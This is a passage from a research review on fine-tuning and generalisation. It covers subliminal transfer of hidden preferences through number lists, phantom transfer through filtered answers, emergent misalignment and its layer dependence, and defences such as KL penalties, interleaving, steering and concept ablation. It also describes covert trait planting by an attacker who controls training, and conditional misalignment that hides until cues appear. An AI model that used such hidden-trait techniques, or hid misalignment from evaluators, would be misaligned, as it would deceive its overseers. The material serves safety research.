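In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explained the inverted U. Using 10,000 lists that Blank and colleagues had released, they reproduced the curve at the shared rate. When they tuned the rate separately at each rank, the rising half of the curve disappeared, and transfer of the preference fell steadily from the lowest ranks to the highest. The weak transfer at low rank had come from undertraining, which may also explain the weak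 low-rank results in Cundy's experiment with insecure code.

Transfer still declined with rank on a larger set of 25,800 lists, where a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%. The decline held for all four animals tested, including dolphins. Full fine-tuning and rank 256 transferred little at any learning rate, so a poor choice of learning rate probably doesn't explain their results.

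With tuning, rank-1 students also acquired two preferences that earlier work had missed, for rabbits and frogs. Both were among the animals for which steering had failed in Blank and colleagues' experiments with the same model. These preferences transferred only within a narrow range of learning rates, and Feng and colleagues ran one seed for each. Still, the result suggests that a failed steering test is not good evidence that a trait will not transfer.

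### Penalties and additional data

Low rank is one way to regularise training, meaning to limit how freely a model can fit its data. If that is why low-rank adapters transfer more, other kinds of regularisation should have the same effect. Feng and colleagues added a penalty to high-rank adapters, applied after each optimiser step with strength λ:

L2: θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

L1: θ ← sign(θ) × max(|θ| − ηλ, 0)

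The L2 penalty shrinks every adapter weight by the same proportion, while the L1 penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. The table shows students trained on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, using the best strength for each penalty. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the update.

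| LoRA rank | Penalty | Answers naming cats (%) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 62 | 4.3 |
| 128 | None | 0 | 36.6 |
| 128 | L1 | 80 | 21.0 |
| 128 | L2 | 78 | 1.4 |
| 256 | L1 | 71 | 44.8 |
| 256 | L2 | 79 | 1.6 |

At rank 128, an L2 penalty, which a developer might add to keep the model close to its original behaviour, raised the preference from nothing to about 80%. It did this by reducing the update to little more than one direction. But the student trained with an L1 penalty at rank 256 still acquired the preference with a fairly spread-out update, so transfer does not require a very concentrated update.

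More data had a similar effect. With 500,000 lists, the preference for cats transferred strongly at every LoRA rank tested and with full fine-tuning. A fully fine-tuned student needed a million lists to acquire a preference for dogs. Extra training on the same lists helped less. After 40 passes over 10,000 lists, the high-rank students still named cats less often than students that had made two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues point out that each new example complicates memorising the data but not learning the pattern behind it.

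*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) offers a more mathematical explanation for teachers whose trait comes from a known steering vector. The student has to infer the vector from noisy samples, and errors that hardly show in any one gradient can dominate the end result. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that moving the student one unit along direction A changes its outputs by 1, and moving it one unit along direction B changes them by 0.1. If sampling noise shifts the target outputs by 0.05, a student that fits them exactly ends up wrong by 0.05 along A and by 0.5 along B. The gradient along B is small, so the larger error builds up only over a long training run.

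A hundred times as much data would cut both errors to a tenth. Freezing or penalising B would also prevent the larger error. If the same thing happens in language models, it would explain why low rank, penalties and extra data can substitute for each other. Full fine-tuning leaves the most directions free to fit noise, so it should need the most data.

### When full fine-tuning does transfer a preference

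Several results contradict the claim that only LoRA transfers preferences.

| Study | Student | Source of the teacher's trait | Number lists | Transfer under full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt | 10,000 | None |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt | 25,800 | 3% name cats |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt | 500,000 | Strong |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Four models, 3–7 billion weights | Steering vector | 10,000 | Yes |
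| Tang and colleagues, AdamW | Pythia-160M | Fine-tuning | 10,000 | None |
| Tang and colleagues, SGD | Pythia-160M | Fine-tuning | 10,000 | Yes, weaker than LoRA |

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) changed the teacher by training a steering vector that made it name the animal. They added the vector as strongly as they could while the teacher still produced proper number lists. Students acquired the preference under full fine-tuning with Adam and under LoRA with SGD, even in models where a prompted teacher had little effect. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tuned learning rate, transfer was about the same at every LoRA rank from 1 to 256. Full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA for owls and cats, but about as well for dogs. The fine-tuning setup therefore seems to matter most when the signal in the data is weak.

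Tang and colleagues varied the optimiser. They trained each student for 20 passes over 10,000 number lists from a teacher with a preference for dogs or lions. With LoRA, SGD transferred the preference at least as well as AdamW, but only at a learning rate several hundred times higher. With full fine-tuning, SGD transferred the preference, but AdamW did not at any of the eight learning rates tested.

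This result is the opposite of what one would expect if subliminal learning needed an adaptive optimiser like Adam. It also comes from a very small model that the training damaged. The students that acquired the trait became worse at predicting ordinary text by roughly 1 to 4 nats, which multiplies their perplexity by about 3 to 55. Damage alone doesn't explain the transfer, since at one learning rate AdamW harmed the model at least as much without transferring the trait.

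In the original setting with Qwen, Feng and colleagues found that SGD needs more varied data than AdamW. Over the same 4,500 steps, a rank-8 student trained with SGD acquired the preference from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 repeated ones, which were enough with AdamW. So Blank and colleagues were probably right that Adam makes transfer easier in that setting, but transfer can happen without it.

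An experiment with an image generator also counts against the LoRA explanation. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a text-and-image model, on 100,000 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, then used the student to encode prompts for the generator. For the prompt "My favorite animal", two fully fine-tuned students raised the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for rank-8 LoRA students. The confidence intervals overlap, and the comparison covers only one animal and one prompt, so it is weak evidence that full fine-tuning transfers more of the preference than LoRA does, but better evidence that full fine-tuning transfers the preference at all.

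The same researchers found that raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 256 barely reduced the student's tendency to name its teacher's favourite. Across six animals and colours, the gain in the answer's log-probability fell from 3.87 to 3.42 nats. A trait can appear in these probabilities before it appears in sampled answers, which may partly explain why the decline looks much smaller than in Nief and colleagues' results. The larger dataset may also contribute.

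Amjith and colleagues also tested whether students acquire a preference for something or just a tendency to mention it. Students of a teacher told to hate cats named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. At least for cats, the favourite-animal test may mostly detect a tendency to mention the animal.

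Only a narrower version of the original claim still holds. With a prompted teacher, AdamW and at most a few tens of thousands of lists, low-rank LoRA transfers a preference that full fine-tuning mostly does not. LoRA greatly reduces the amount of data needed to transfer the preference, but the preference can also spread without LoRA.

### Ordinary answers and selected preferences

Feng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two related settings with more realistic data. In one, called phantom transfer, the teacher has a preference for a target such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and it answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing lists of numbers. Filters remove any answer that refers to the target, and a Gemma student with 4 billion weights then trains on the rest.

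After training on the Catholicism data, students named Catholicism in 54% of relevant answers at rank 8, 26% at rank 256 and 14% under full fine-tuning. An L2 penalty raised the rank-256 result to 52%, but a similar penalty raised the full fine-tuning result only to 21%. Regularisation therefore does not always remove the difference between low-rank and full fine-tuning.

The data in this setting carry some meaning. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence", and filtering the answers with a different judge model roughly halved the transfer at rank 1. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text can transfer positive feelings about the same three targets between different model families, which also suggests the text contains clues that any model could use.

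In logit-linear selection, nobody generates new text. The researchers start with an existing dataset in which each prompt p has a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. They score each pair by how much a system prompt s, such as one about loving owls, increases a model's preference for r⁺:

w = [log π(r⁺|p, s) − log π(r⁻|p, s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)]

If the model favours r⁺ by 2.0 with the owl prompt and by 1.5 without it, w is 0.5. The student trained only on high-scoring pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Feng and colleagues counted how many of the student's short stories contained owls.

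Wherever the preference transferred, low-rank adapters transferred it more strongly than full fine-tuning, although the trend across LoRA ranks was weaker than with numbers. In DPO, β controls a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 increased transfer at every rank and under full fine-tuning, but raising it to 0.64 undid some or all of the gain. A KL penalty applied to other subjects had kept bad medical advice from spreading, so a penalty's effect depends on where it applies and how strong it is.

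### Whether regularisation favours simple traits

Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simpler solutions, and that liking cats is a simple change to a model that already knows about cats. An unrestricted student can instead fit accidental details of the lists it sees. If so, the best rank for transfer should depend on the trait, since the rank should be high enough to represent the trait but leave little spare capacity.

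They tested this with a toy experiment from Cloud and colleagues' original work. A small network, the teacher, learns to classify handwritten digits. A student with the same starting weights then learns to copy some of the teacher's outputs that are unrelated to digits, using images of random noise. The student learns to recognise digits without seeing any. Unlike the preference for cats, this ability transferred poorly at rank 1 and best at ranks of about 8 to 64. When they limited the teacher's update to a given rank, the student's accuracy stopped improving near that rank.

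A more complex trait in a language model gave a similar result. The teacher, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, answered in French when a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for number lists learned this habit best at ranks 3 to 8, and less well at ranks 1 and 2 or at 32 and above. Full fine-tuning did not transfer it at any learning rate, even when only the attention matrices could change.

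The fully fine-tuned students matched their teacher's number probabilities as closely as the LoRA students did, so the French experiment is one of the clearest cases of two setups fitting the same data equally well but generalising differently. However, the experiment used only one teacher and a single run for full fine-tuning. The teacher was a rank-8 adapter, so the best student rank might depend on how the researchers made the teacher rather than on the trait's complexity.

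A third trait, skill at counting letters, fits the pattern less well. Students improved about equally at every rank from 1 to 128, but only about half as much with full fine-tuning.

### Choosing the learning rate by the strongest transfer

For their main results, Feng and colleagues use the learning rate that transfers the trait most strongly at each rank, excluding models that no longer write coherently. This is a sensible way to test whether a setup can transfer a trait, which is useful if the concern is an attacker who controls the training. It is less informative about ordinary fine-tuning, because a developer who doesn't know about the trait can't tune for it. Picking the best of several noisy runs also tends to exaggerate the effect.

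A developer would more likely choose the learning rate with the lowest loss on held-out data. When Feng and colleagues did this with number lists, transfer still fell with rank for cats and dolphins. For owls and dogs, the learning rates chosen this way were too low for much transfer at any rank, so the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning largely disappeared.

In phantom transfer, the choice made little difference. Even at the learning rates with the lowest held-out loss, every LoRA rank transferred the preference more strongly than full fine-tuning. A developer who tuned LoRA in the normal way on those ordinary-looking answers would therefore have unintentionally trained the hidden preference into the model.

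## Training only some layers or weights of a language model

Most of the students trained on number lists had adapters in every layer, so raising the rank added trainable weights throughout the network. Those experiments can't show whether the location of the trained weights matters separately from their number. Location does matter for image classifiers, where the best block to train depended on how the new images differed from the old ones. For language models, some of the most direct evidence comes from a subliminal learning experiment that AI agents came up with.

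### Hidden preferences and the early layers

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave the topic to Station, an environment in which six AI agents choose their own research questions, run experiments and read each other's results. Like Nief and colleagues, the agents found that a preference for cats transferred at moderate LoRA ranks but not at rank 128. They then got it to transfer at rank 128 by putting adapters only in the first half of the network.

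Du and Chung repeated the experiment with five animals. They compared adapters on layers 0–13 with adapters on all 28 layers, using three seeds per condition.

| Answers naming the animal (%) | Untrained | Rank 128, all layers | Rank 128, layers 0–13 | Rank 256, all layers | Rank 256, layers 0–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5.7 | 4.4 | 30.2 | 5.5 | 18.8 |
| Eagle | 1.1 | 2.8 | 64.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |
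| Owl | 0.3 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 14.0 |
| Bear | 7.1 | 9.2 | 33.7 | 6.7 | 27.3 |
| Dragonfly | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Early-layer training did better for every animal at both ranks, although the results for eagles varied widely between seeds. The number of trained weights can't explain the difference, because rank-256 adapters on 14 layers have as many trainable weights as rank-128 adapters on 28 layers but transferred every preference far more strongly (62.4% against 2.8% for eagles).

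Training only the early layers is therefore enough to transfer the preference, which fits Nief and colleagues' finding that a trained student's early MLP adapters held most of it. More surprisingly, training the later layers as well made transfer worse. The later adapters may fit accidental details of the number lists, leaving less error to train the early ones. Alternatively, the early adapters might learn the preference and the later ones cancel it. Switching off the later adapters in a student trained on all layers would help distinguish these explanations, because the preference should reappear only if the later adapters were cancelling it.

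Du and Chung also varied how many early layers had adapters, using cats and rank 128.

| Layers with adapters | Answers naming cats, average (%) | Range over three seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 | 40.9 | 29.4–51.4 |
| First 8 | 47.6 | 40.4–52.8 |
| First 10 | 40.5 | 32.1–46.3 |
| First 12 | 38.3 | 33.6–41.9 |
| First 14 | 30.2 | 20.7–37.7 |
| First 16 | 25.9 | 23.2–29.0 |

The peak at 8 layers could be due to chance, since the ranges for 6 to 12 layers overlap. The decline from 8 to 16 layers is clearer, because the worst seed with 8 layers beat the best seed with 16.

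The main gap in this experiment is the learning rate. Du and Chung leave open how it interacts with the rank, the choice of layers and the amount of data. At a shared learning rate, adapters on half the layers probably change the model less per step than adapters on all of them, so the rate may simply have suited the early-layer students better. Feng and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because their rank-256 students with adapters in every layer acquired little of the preference from small datasets at any learning rate. A fair test would tune the rate for each choice of layers and add a condition that trains only layers 14–27.

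### One layer at a time

A rank-1 adapter in a single layer can make a model broadly misaligned, and how misaligned the model becomes depends on the layer. In the comments on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna Soligo and Ed Turner report that single-layer adapters cause the most misalignment in layers 20–28 of a 48-layer model. Adding a misalignment direction as a steering vector is also most effective in those layers.

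They also mention an exception to the usual preference for the general solution. An adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31 can learn to give harmful answers only on the training topic, without any penalty to keep it narrow. But it learns poorly, giving few harmful answers even on that topic. In layers above 31, single rank-1 adapters stop working.

A late adapter has few frozen layers after it, perhaps too few to turn its small effect into either a general change of character or good imitations of the training answers. If so, moving the adapter later would reduce the unwanted generalisation mainly by reducing what the model learns. The comments give no rates for these layers, so the narrow solution could be due to undertraining, as it was for the low-rank adapters that barely learned insecure code.

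Training the middle layers of the network works best for inducing emergent misalignment, while a hidden preference for cats transferred best through roughly the first third of the layers. The experiments used different models and kinds of adapter, so the exact depths aren't comparable. Still, a developer shouldn't expect one set of layers to control every trait.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

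Fine-tuned weights can change how the model processes the prompt or how it chooses each word of the answer. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, separated these two effects using the KV cache, which stores the keys and values each attention layer has computed for earlier tokens. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens affect later ones only through these keys and values.

Researchers fine-tuned three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 12 tasks, using rank-32 LoRA and training a separate copy for each task. They then had the fine-tuned model read a prompt and gave its cache to the original model, which wrote the answer. They also did the reverse. In some tests they replaced the cache for the prompt only, and in others they also replaced the cache for the answer so far.

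| Type of behaviour | Tasks | Original model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the original cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Answer in German, write in lower case, refuse, reason step by step | Usually shows the behaviour | Usually loses it |
| Dispositions | Misalignment from three kinds of bad advice, agreeing with false claims | Often shows it, especially with more of the cache | Mostly loses it |
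| Capabilities | Extract data as JSON, parse sentences, convert Georgian or Hungarian spelling to pronunciation | Mostly fails, with partial success on pronunciation | Mostly keeps it if only the prompt's cache changes |

For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after training on bad medical advice. The original model gave none on its own, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far. So in this case the altered cache reproduced most of the misalignment, even though the original model generated every word.

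Much of the effect came from a few token positions, such as the system prompt, the markers between turns and the last token of the prompt. These tokens were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning writes something like a steering vector into these positions, which activates behaviour the original model could already produce.

### Separating a skill from a disposition

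If this pattern holds generally, a developer could keep a skill and drop an unwanted disposition by having the original model read the prompt and the fine-tuned model write the answer. Loos and Eberle raise this possibility, and some of their results support it. When fine-tuned models used the original model's prompt cache, misalignment fell to 0% in LoRA models and to at most 2% in fully fine-tuned ones, while models trained to extract JSON kept that skill. But each model had learned only one task, so a better test would train a single model on data that teach both a skill and a bad disposition.

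The learning rate is a bigger problem. Loos and Eberle used 10⁻⁵ in their main experiments, which is low for LoRA. At that rate, Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering in German when it had the original prompt cache. It still answered in German 64% of the time at 10⁻⁴ and 86% of the time at 2 × 10⁻⁴, the rate Nief and colleagues used. At higher rates, the fine-tuned weights evidently also learn to produce the behaviour while the model is writing its answer. Misalignment showed a similar but less certain trend.

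Full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve as LoRA, but at learning rates about 7.7 times lower. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 60–62% of answers stayed in German. To find out why, Loos and Eberle trained only the matrices that LoRA normally adapts, but allowed any change to them, and 53% of answers stayed in German. The difference from LoRA therefore came mostly from the form of the update, not the extra weights. LoRA's rank had no effect at 10⁻⁵, but at 5 × 10⁻⁵ the share of German answers rose from 10–17% at low ranks to 65% at rank 512.

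The skill and disposition tasks also differ in how well the original model could already do them. Loos and Eberle chose capabilities that the original model struggled with, while asking for a convention was usually enough to get it. What survives the swap may therefore depend on whether the original model can produce the behaviour on request, rather than on whether the behaviour is a skill or a disposition. An unwanted trait that needs new skills might survive, and a skill that the model already has might not. Loos and Eberle also cite work in which researchers trained a cache directly and matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, so a cache can carry some capabilities even if ordinary fine-tuning doesn't put them there.

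Replacing the cache could remove good behaviour too. At the default learning rate, it removed refusal along with other conventions. Loos and Eberle also cite a study in which most instruction-tuned models became more harmful when they used a base model's cache.

### Biases, random subsets and frozen safety layers

Developers can also choose individual weights instead of layers. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Ploner and Akbik (2024) compared several ways to choose them on four language tasks with RoBERTa-base, tuning the learning rate for each method and task. In the table, the last three methods train about the same number of weights. The third column shows how far the model's score at guessing masked words in ordinary text fell after fine-tuning, a rough measure of lost general ability.

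| Trained weights | Average task score | Fall in masked-word score (points) | Training score minus test score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.3 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 93.5 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Random subset | 93.0 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Biases only | 92.7 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Subset with the largest gradients | 92.8 | 11.6 | 0.8 |

A random subset did about as well on the tasks as a carefully chosen one, but only with the right learning rate. On a sentiment test, its best rate was 10 times the best rate for biases and 70 times that for the large-gradient subset. With a single shared rate, the random subset would probably have done much worse. Much smaller random subsets did worse.

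The abilities the models lost are more relevant to traits. Training only the biases reduced the ability to predict masked words almost twice as much as training a random subset of the same size, with similar task scores. A bias adds the same amount on every input, which could explain why its effects spread to ordinary text. But training the large-gradient subset reduced that ability nearly as much, so a simpler explanation may be that both methods train weights that strongly influence the model's output. Bias-only training also had the smallest gap between training and test scores among the methods in the table, so a small gap doesn't show that a method preserves the model's other abilities.

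A related idea is to freeze a model's "safety layers", the layers that seem most important for refusing harmful requests, during later fine-tuning. The behaviour of these layers can still change even though their weights don't. Training an earlier layer changes the inputs they receive, and training a later one can change the effect of their output. In Du and Chung's experiments, freezing half the network even made an unintended trait spread more. A test of whether the choice of layers matters should compare freezing the safety layers with freezing the same number of other layers, when both models perform equally well on the new task.

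### Does reinforcement learning change only a small subnetwork?

In the methods described so far, the developer decides which weights can change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after training and concluded that reinforcement learning changes only 5–30% of the weights, even when the developer leaves all of them trainable. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94%. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread fairly evenly over the layers, and the updates were nearly full rank, so this is a different kind of restriction from LoRA's.

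They then repeated two training runs with every weight outside the subnetwork frozen. Average scores were slightly higher than in the original runs, rising from 40.3% to 41.9% in one and from 69.8% to 72.2% in the other. More than 90% of the final weights matched those of the original runs, but much of that agreement is automatic, because the weights outside the subnetwork keep their starting values in both versions. The scores are better evidence that the other weights weren't needed. However, finding the subnetwork required a full training run.

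By contrast, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that none of the weights counted as changed after reinforcement learning on mathematics, either in a fully fine-tuned 14-billion-weight model or in a 32-billion-weight model trained with LoRA. Verma calls the update "a diffuse field of tiny shifts" and rejects the subnetwork claim.

These results can both be correct, because they use different thresholds. Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as changed if it moves by more than 0.00001. Verma counts it only if it moves by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same matrix. If that standard deviation is 0.02, a plausible value chosen here for illustration, Verma's threshold is 0.0002, which is 20 times Mukherjee and colleagues' threshold.

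Rounding adds a further complication because most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a format in which larger numbers are spaced further apart. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts any change in the stored value, however small. The next table shows the smallest stored change that counts under each rule.

| Rule | Weight near 0.001 | Weight near 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
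| Any change in the stored value (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.000008 | 0.00012 |
| More than 0.00001 (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 0.000015 | 0.00012 |
| More than 1% of a standard deviation of 0.02 (Verma) | 0.00021 | 0.00024 |

The fixed threshold of 0.00001 misses some real changes to small weights. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' models, lowering it to 0.00000001 raised the share of weights counted as changed from 4% to 28%. In another, the share rose from 19% to 48%, well above the 5–30% range. Using their own rule, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had changed 8–64% of the weights, depending on the model, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 81–99%.

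Verma's measurement supports calling the weight changes "tiny" better than it supports calling them "diffuse". If no weight changes by more than a high threshold, the smaller changes could still be confined to a few weights or spread over all of them.

### Why so many stored weights stay the same

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives better evidence that the underlying changes are spread widely across the weights. At each step of its reinforcement learning runs, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but only about 1% of the stored values changed. A step has to be larger than roughly |w|/256 to change the stored value of a weight w. At the learning rate used, a typical step with the Adam optimiser is about 0.000003, which is large enough to change only weights smaller than about 0.0008.

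Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small steps can add up. A weight of 0.02 would need about 26 such steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. A higher learning rate should therefore make the subnetwork look larger. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the rate. This also complicates the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which typically uses higher rates.

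The training data also affect how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning of a model on its own correct answers changed only about 9% of its weights. Answers to which a model already assigns high probability require little change, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' view that training on such answers also limits forgetting.

Rounding doesn't fully explain which weights change. Across five reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model, Zhu and colleagues found that the sets of changed weights overlapped more than they would by chance. In one set of attention matrices, the overlap was 0.58, against an expected 0.43. Rounding could produce some of this overlap, since small weights register changes more easily. But the choice of which weights to train also affected how well reinforcement learning worked. Training only small weights outside the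 matrix's main directions gave results close to full training, while training only weights aligned with those directions did much worse.

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most of the changes in the intermediate layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues had found them spread evenly. In a comparison of two models trained with reinforcement learning, the updates to the same layer were nearly perpendicular. Two runs can therefore change many of the same weights but move them in unrelated directions, so a shared subnetwork doesn't imply that the models behave alike.

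Tiny weight changes can also have large effects. In Verma's fully fine-tuned model, where no weight crossed the threshold, accuracy on a competition mathematics test in the model's "thinking" mode fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. A LoRA model of the same size stayed at 46.7%, but it trained for half as many steps. LoRA also left the embedding and output layers frozen, and Verma suggests that changes to those layers may have caused the drop in accuracy. Full fine-tuning with only those layers frozen would test this.

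## Penalising or blocking directions during training

Choosing which layers or weights to train is an indirect way to control what a model generalises. A developer who can identify the unwanted trait in advance has more direct options, such as penalising changes to the model's outputs, mixing in examples of good behaviour, or preventing the activations from shifting along a particular direction. A useful defence must stop the trait from spreading while still letting the model learn its task.

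### Penalties and harmless examples

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences that a company could use when customers fine-tune its models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B with rank-32 LoRA on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, using 5,400 examples of each. They counted misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight general questions, asked in three formats. They also counted harmful answers to new questions from the training domain, to check whether the model could still learn the narrow task.

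One defence is a KL penalty on the training examples themselves, which works against learning the narrow task as well as the broad trait. A similar penalty, applied to subjects other than medicine, had produced a model that was harmful only about medicine. Another defence, LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between the new and original activations at every fifth layer.

Interleaving adds ordinary, harmless conversations to the training data, here 5% extra. Kaczér and colleagues tried both a random sample and a selection of conversations that misaligned models predict poorly. The score for each conversation is

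score = (average loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops conversations with a very low loss from dominating. If an answer has a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the aligned one, it scores about 0.5. The misaligned models had trained on other domains, so the company doesn't need to have seen the customer's data before. The researchers also removed refusals, which scored highly but made the trained models less coherent.

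The table averages results over the four datasets. It includes preventative steering, which adds an "evil" vector during training and is explained below.

| Defence | Misaligned on general questions, 7B (%) | Harmful in training domain, 7B (%) | Misaligned on general questions, 32B (%) | Harmful in training domain, 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
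| Feature-distance penalty (LDIFS) | 18.8 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Random conversations | 2.2 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Selected conversations | 1.0 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |

The KL penalty removed most of the general misalignment but also about half of the narrow learning. The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect, even as its strength rose from 0.01 to 1. The model learned the narrow task as well as before, so even the strongest penalty may have been too weak. Interleaving gave the best balance, as it greatly reduced general misalignment with little loss of narrow learning. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences between methods are not reliable.

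A company would also want customers to be able to teach models harmless new skills. The next table shows accuracy on several such tasks. In the "swapped operators" task, arithmetic symbols swap meanings, and the ranges cover three levels of difficulty.

| Accuracy (%) | No defence | KL penalty | LDIFS | Selected conversations | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, normal operators | 37.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 36.8 |
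| Algebra, swapped operators | 30.0–37.7 | 0–1.0 | 29.4–37.7 | 32.5–38.5 | 31.8–39.2 |
| Questions in Faroese | 41.6 | 44.6 | 39.5 | 40.3 | 48.8 |
| School mathematics, reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 87.7 | – | 91.3 (random) | 38.3 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned almost nothing about swapped operators, presumably because the original model gave the correct answers very low probabilities. Yet the penalty did no harm in Faroese, where the original model had scored zero. A developer therefore can't easily predict how much harm the penalty will do on a new task.

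Preventative steering did no harm in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it left a 3-billion-weight model well below its starting accuracy of 66.3%. The added vector probably makes it harder for the model to find good answers itself, which reinforcement learning requires.

Safe LoRA projects LoRA updates onto a direction associated with alignment, but only after training, so it can't influence which solution training finds.

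### Is it enough to add good examples?

Interleaving worked less well in other studies. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the harm to medicine. *Selective Generalization* found that a model trained with added alignment data overfitted to those examples without staying aligned more generally. Giving the examples enough weight to prevent misalignment reduced the model's performance on the task.

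Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights and found that making the evaluation prompts longer substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. It found no single property of the added data that explained the conflicting results.

A defence can also hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models behaved well on ordinary questions after common interventions but became broadly misaligned again when the questions contained cues from the training data. For example, models trained on data containing only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings. A low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in contexts resembling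 its harmful training examples.

### Projecting a direction out

Penalties on outputs and activations oppose change of every kind. Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, opposes change only along chosen directions. As Drake and Eberstadt describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Find directions in the activations that correspond to the unwanted concept. Casademunt and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can try to interpret.
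2. Fine-tune the model while removing these directions from its activations in every forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output.
3. Stop removing them when training ends, and use the model normally.

Step 2 is the same ablation that researchers apply to finished models, but during training it also changes the gradients. If p is the removed direction, scaled to length 1, and g is the gradient of the loss just after the removal, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is

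g − (g·p)p

If p is the first of two axes and g is (3, 4), the earlier layers receive (0, 4). Moving the activations along p at that point can no longer lower the loss, so training has to fit the data in some other way. Once the removal stops, the model can use p as it did before fine-tuning, but training has not directly rewarded it for using p more.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. It takes a lot of preparation because someone has to find and interpret suitable directions for each model.

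Drake and Eberstadt tested a simpler version that removes only their persona direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA and removed the direction in a group of late layers. The table shows the range over three seeds.

| Direction removed during training | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, coherent prose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8–5.5 | 6.1–7.4 |
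| Random | 4.4–6.0 | 5.1–10.0 |
| Persona | 0.8–1.6 | 0.8–2.0 |

Removing a random direction made little difference, so the improvement depends on the persona direction. However, the answers used to calculate that direction came from the eight test questions, so the method might work less well on other questions.

It is also unclear how much of the habit of writing insecure code the model kept. In one seed, 8.0% of its code was insecure after training without the persona direction, compared with 10.4% after training without a random direction. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the model retained the narrow skill. But even a fully fine-tuned model trained on secure code wrote insecure code 9.7% of the time, so 8.0% is not good evidence of a learned habit.

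*BLOCK-EM* found that constraining a fixed set of internal features during training reduced misalignment by up to 95% across six fine-tuning domains, without lowering performance on the intended task. But misalignment came back when fine-tuning continued for long enough, and the paper gives evidence that it did so through other features or layers. Any method that blocks selected directions carries this risk, because other changes to the model can still reduce the training loss.

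### Adding the unwanted vector

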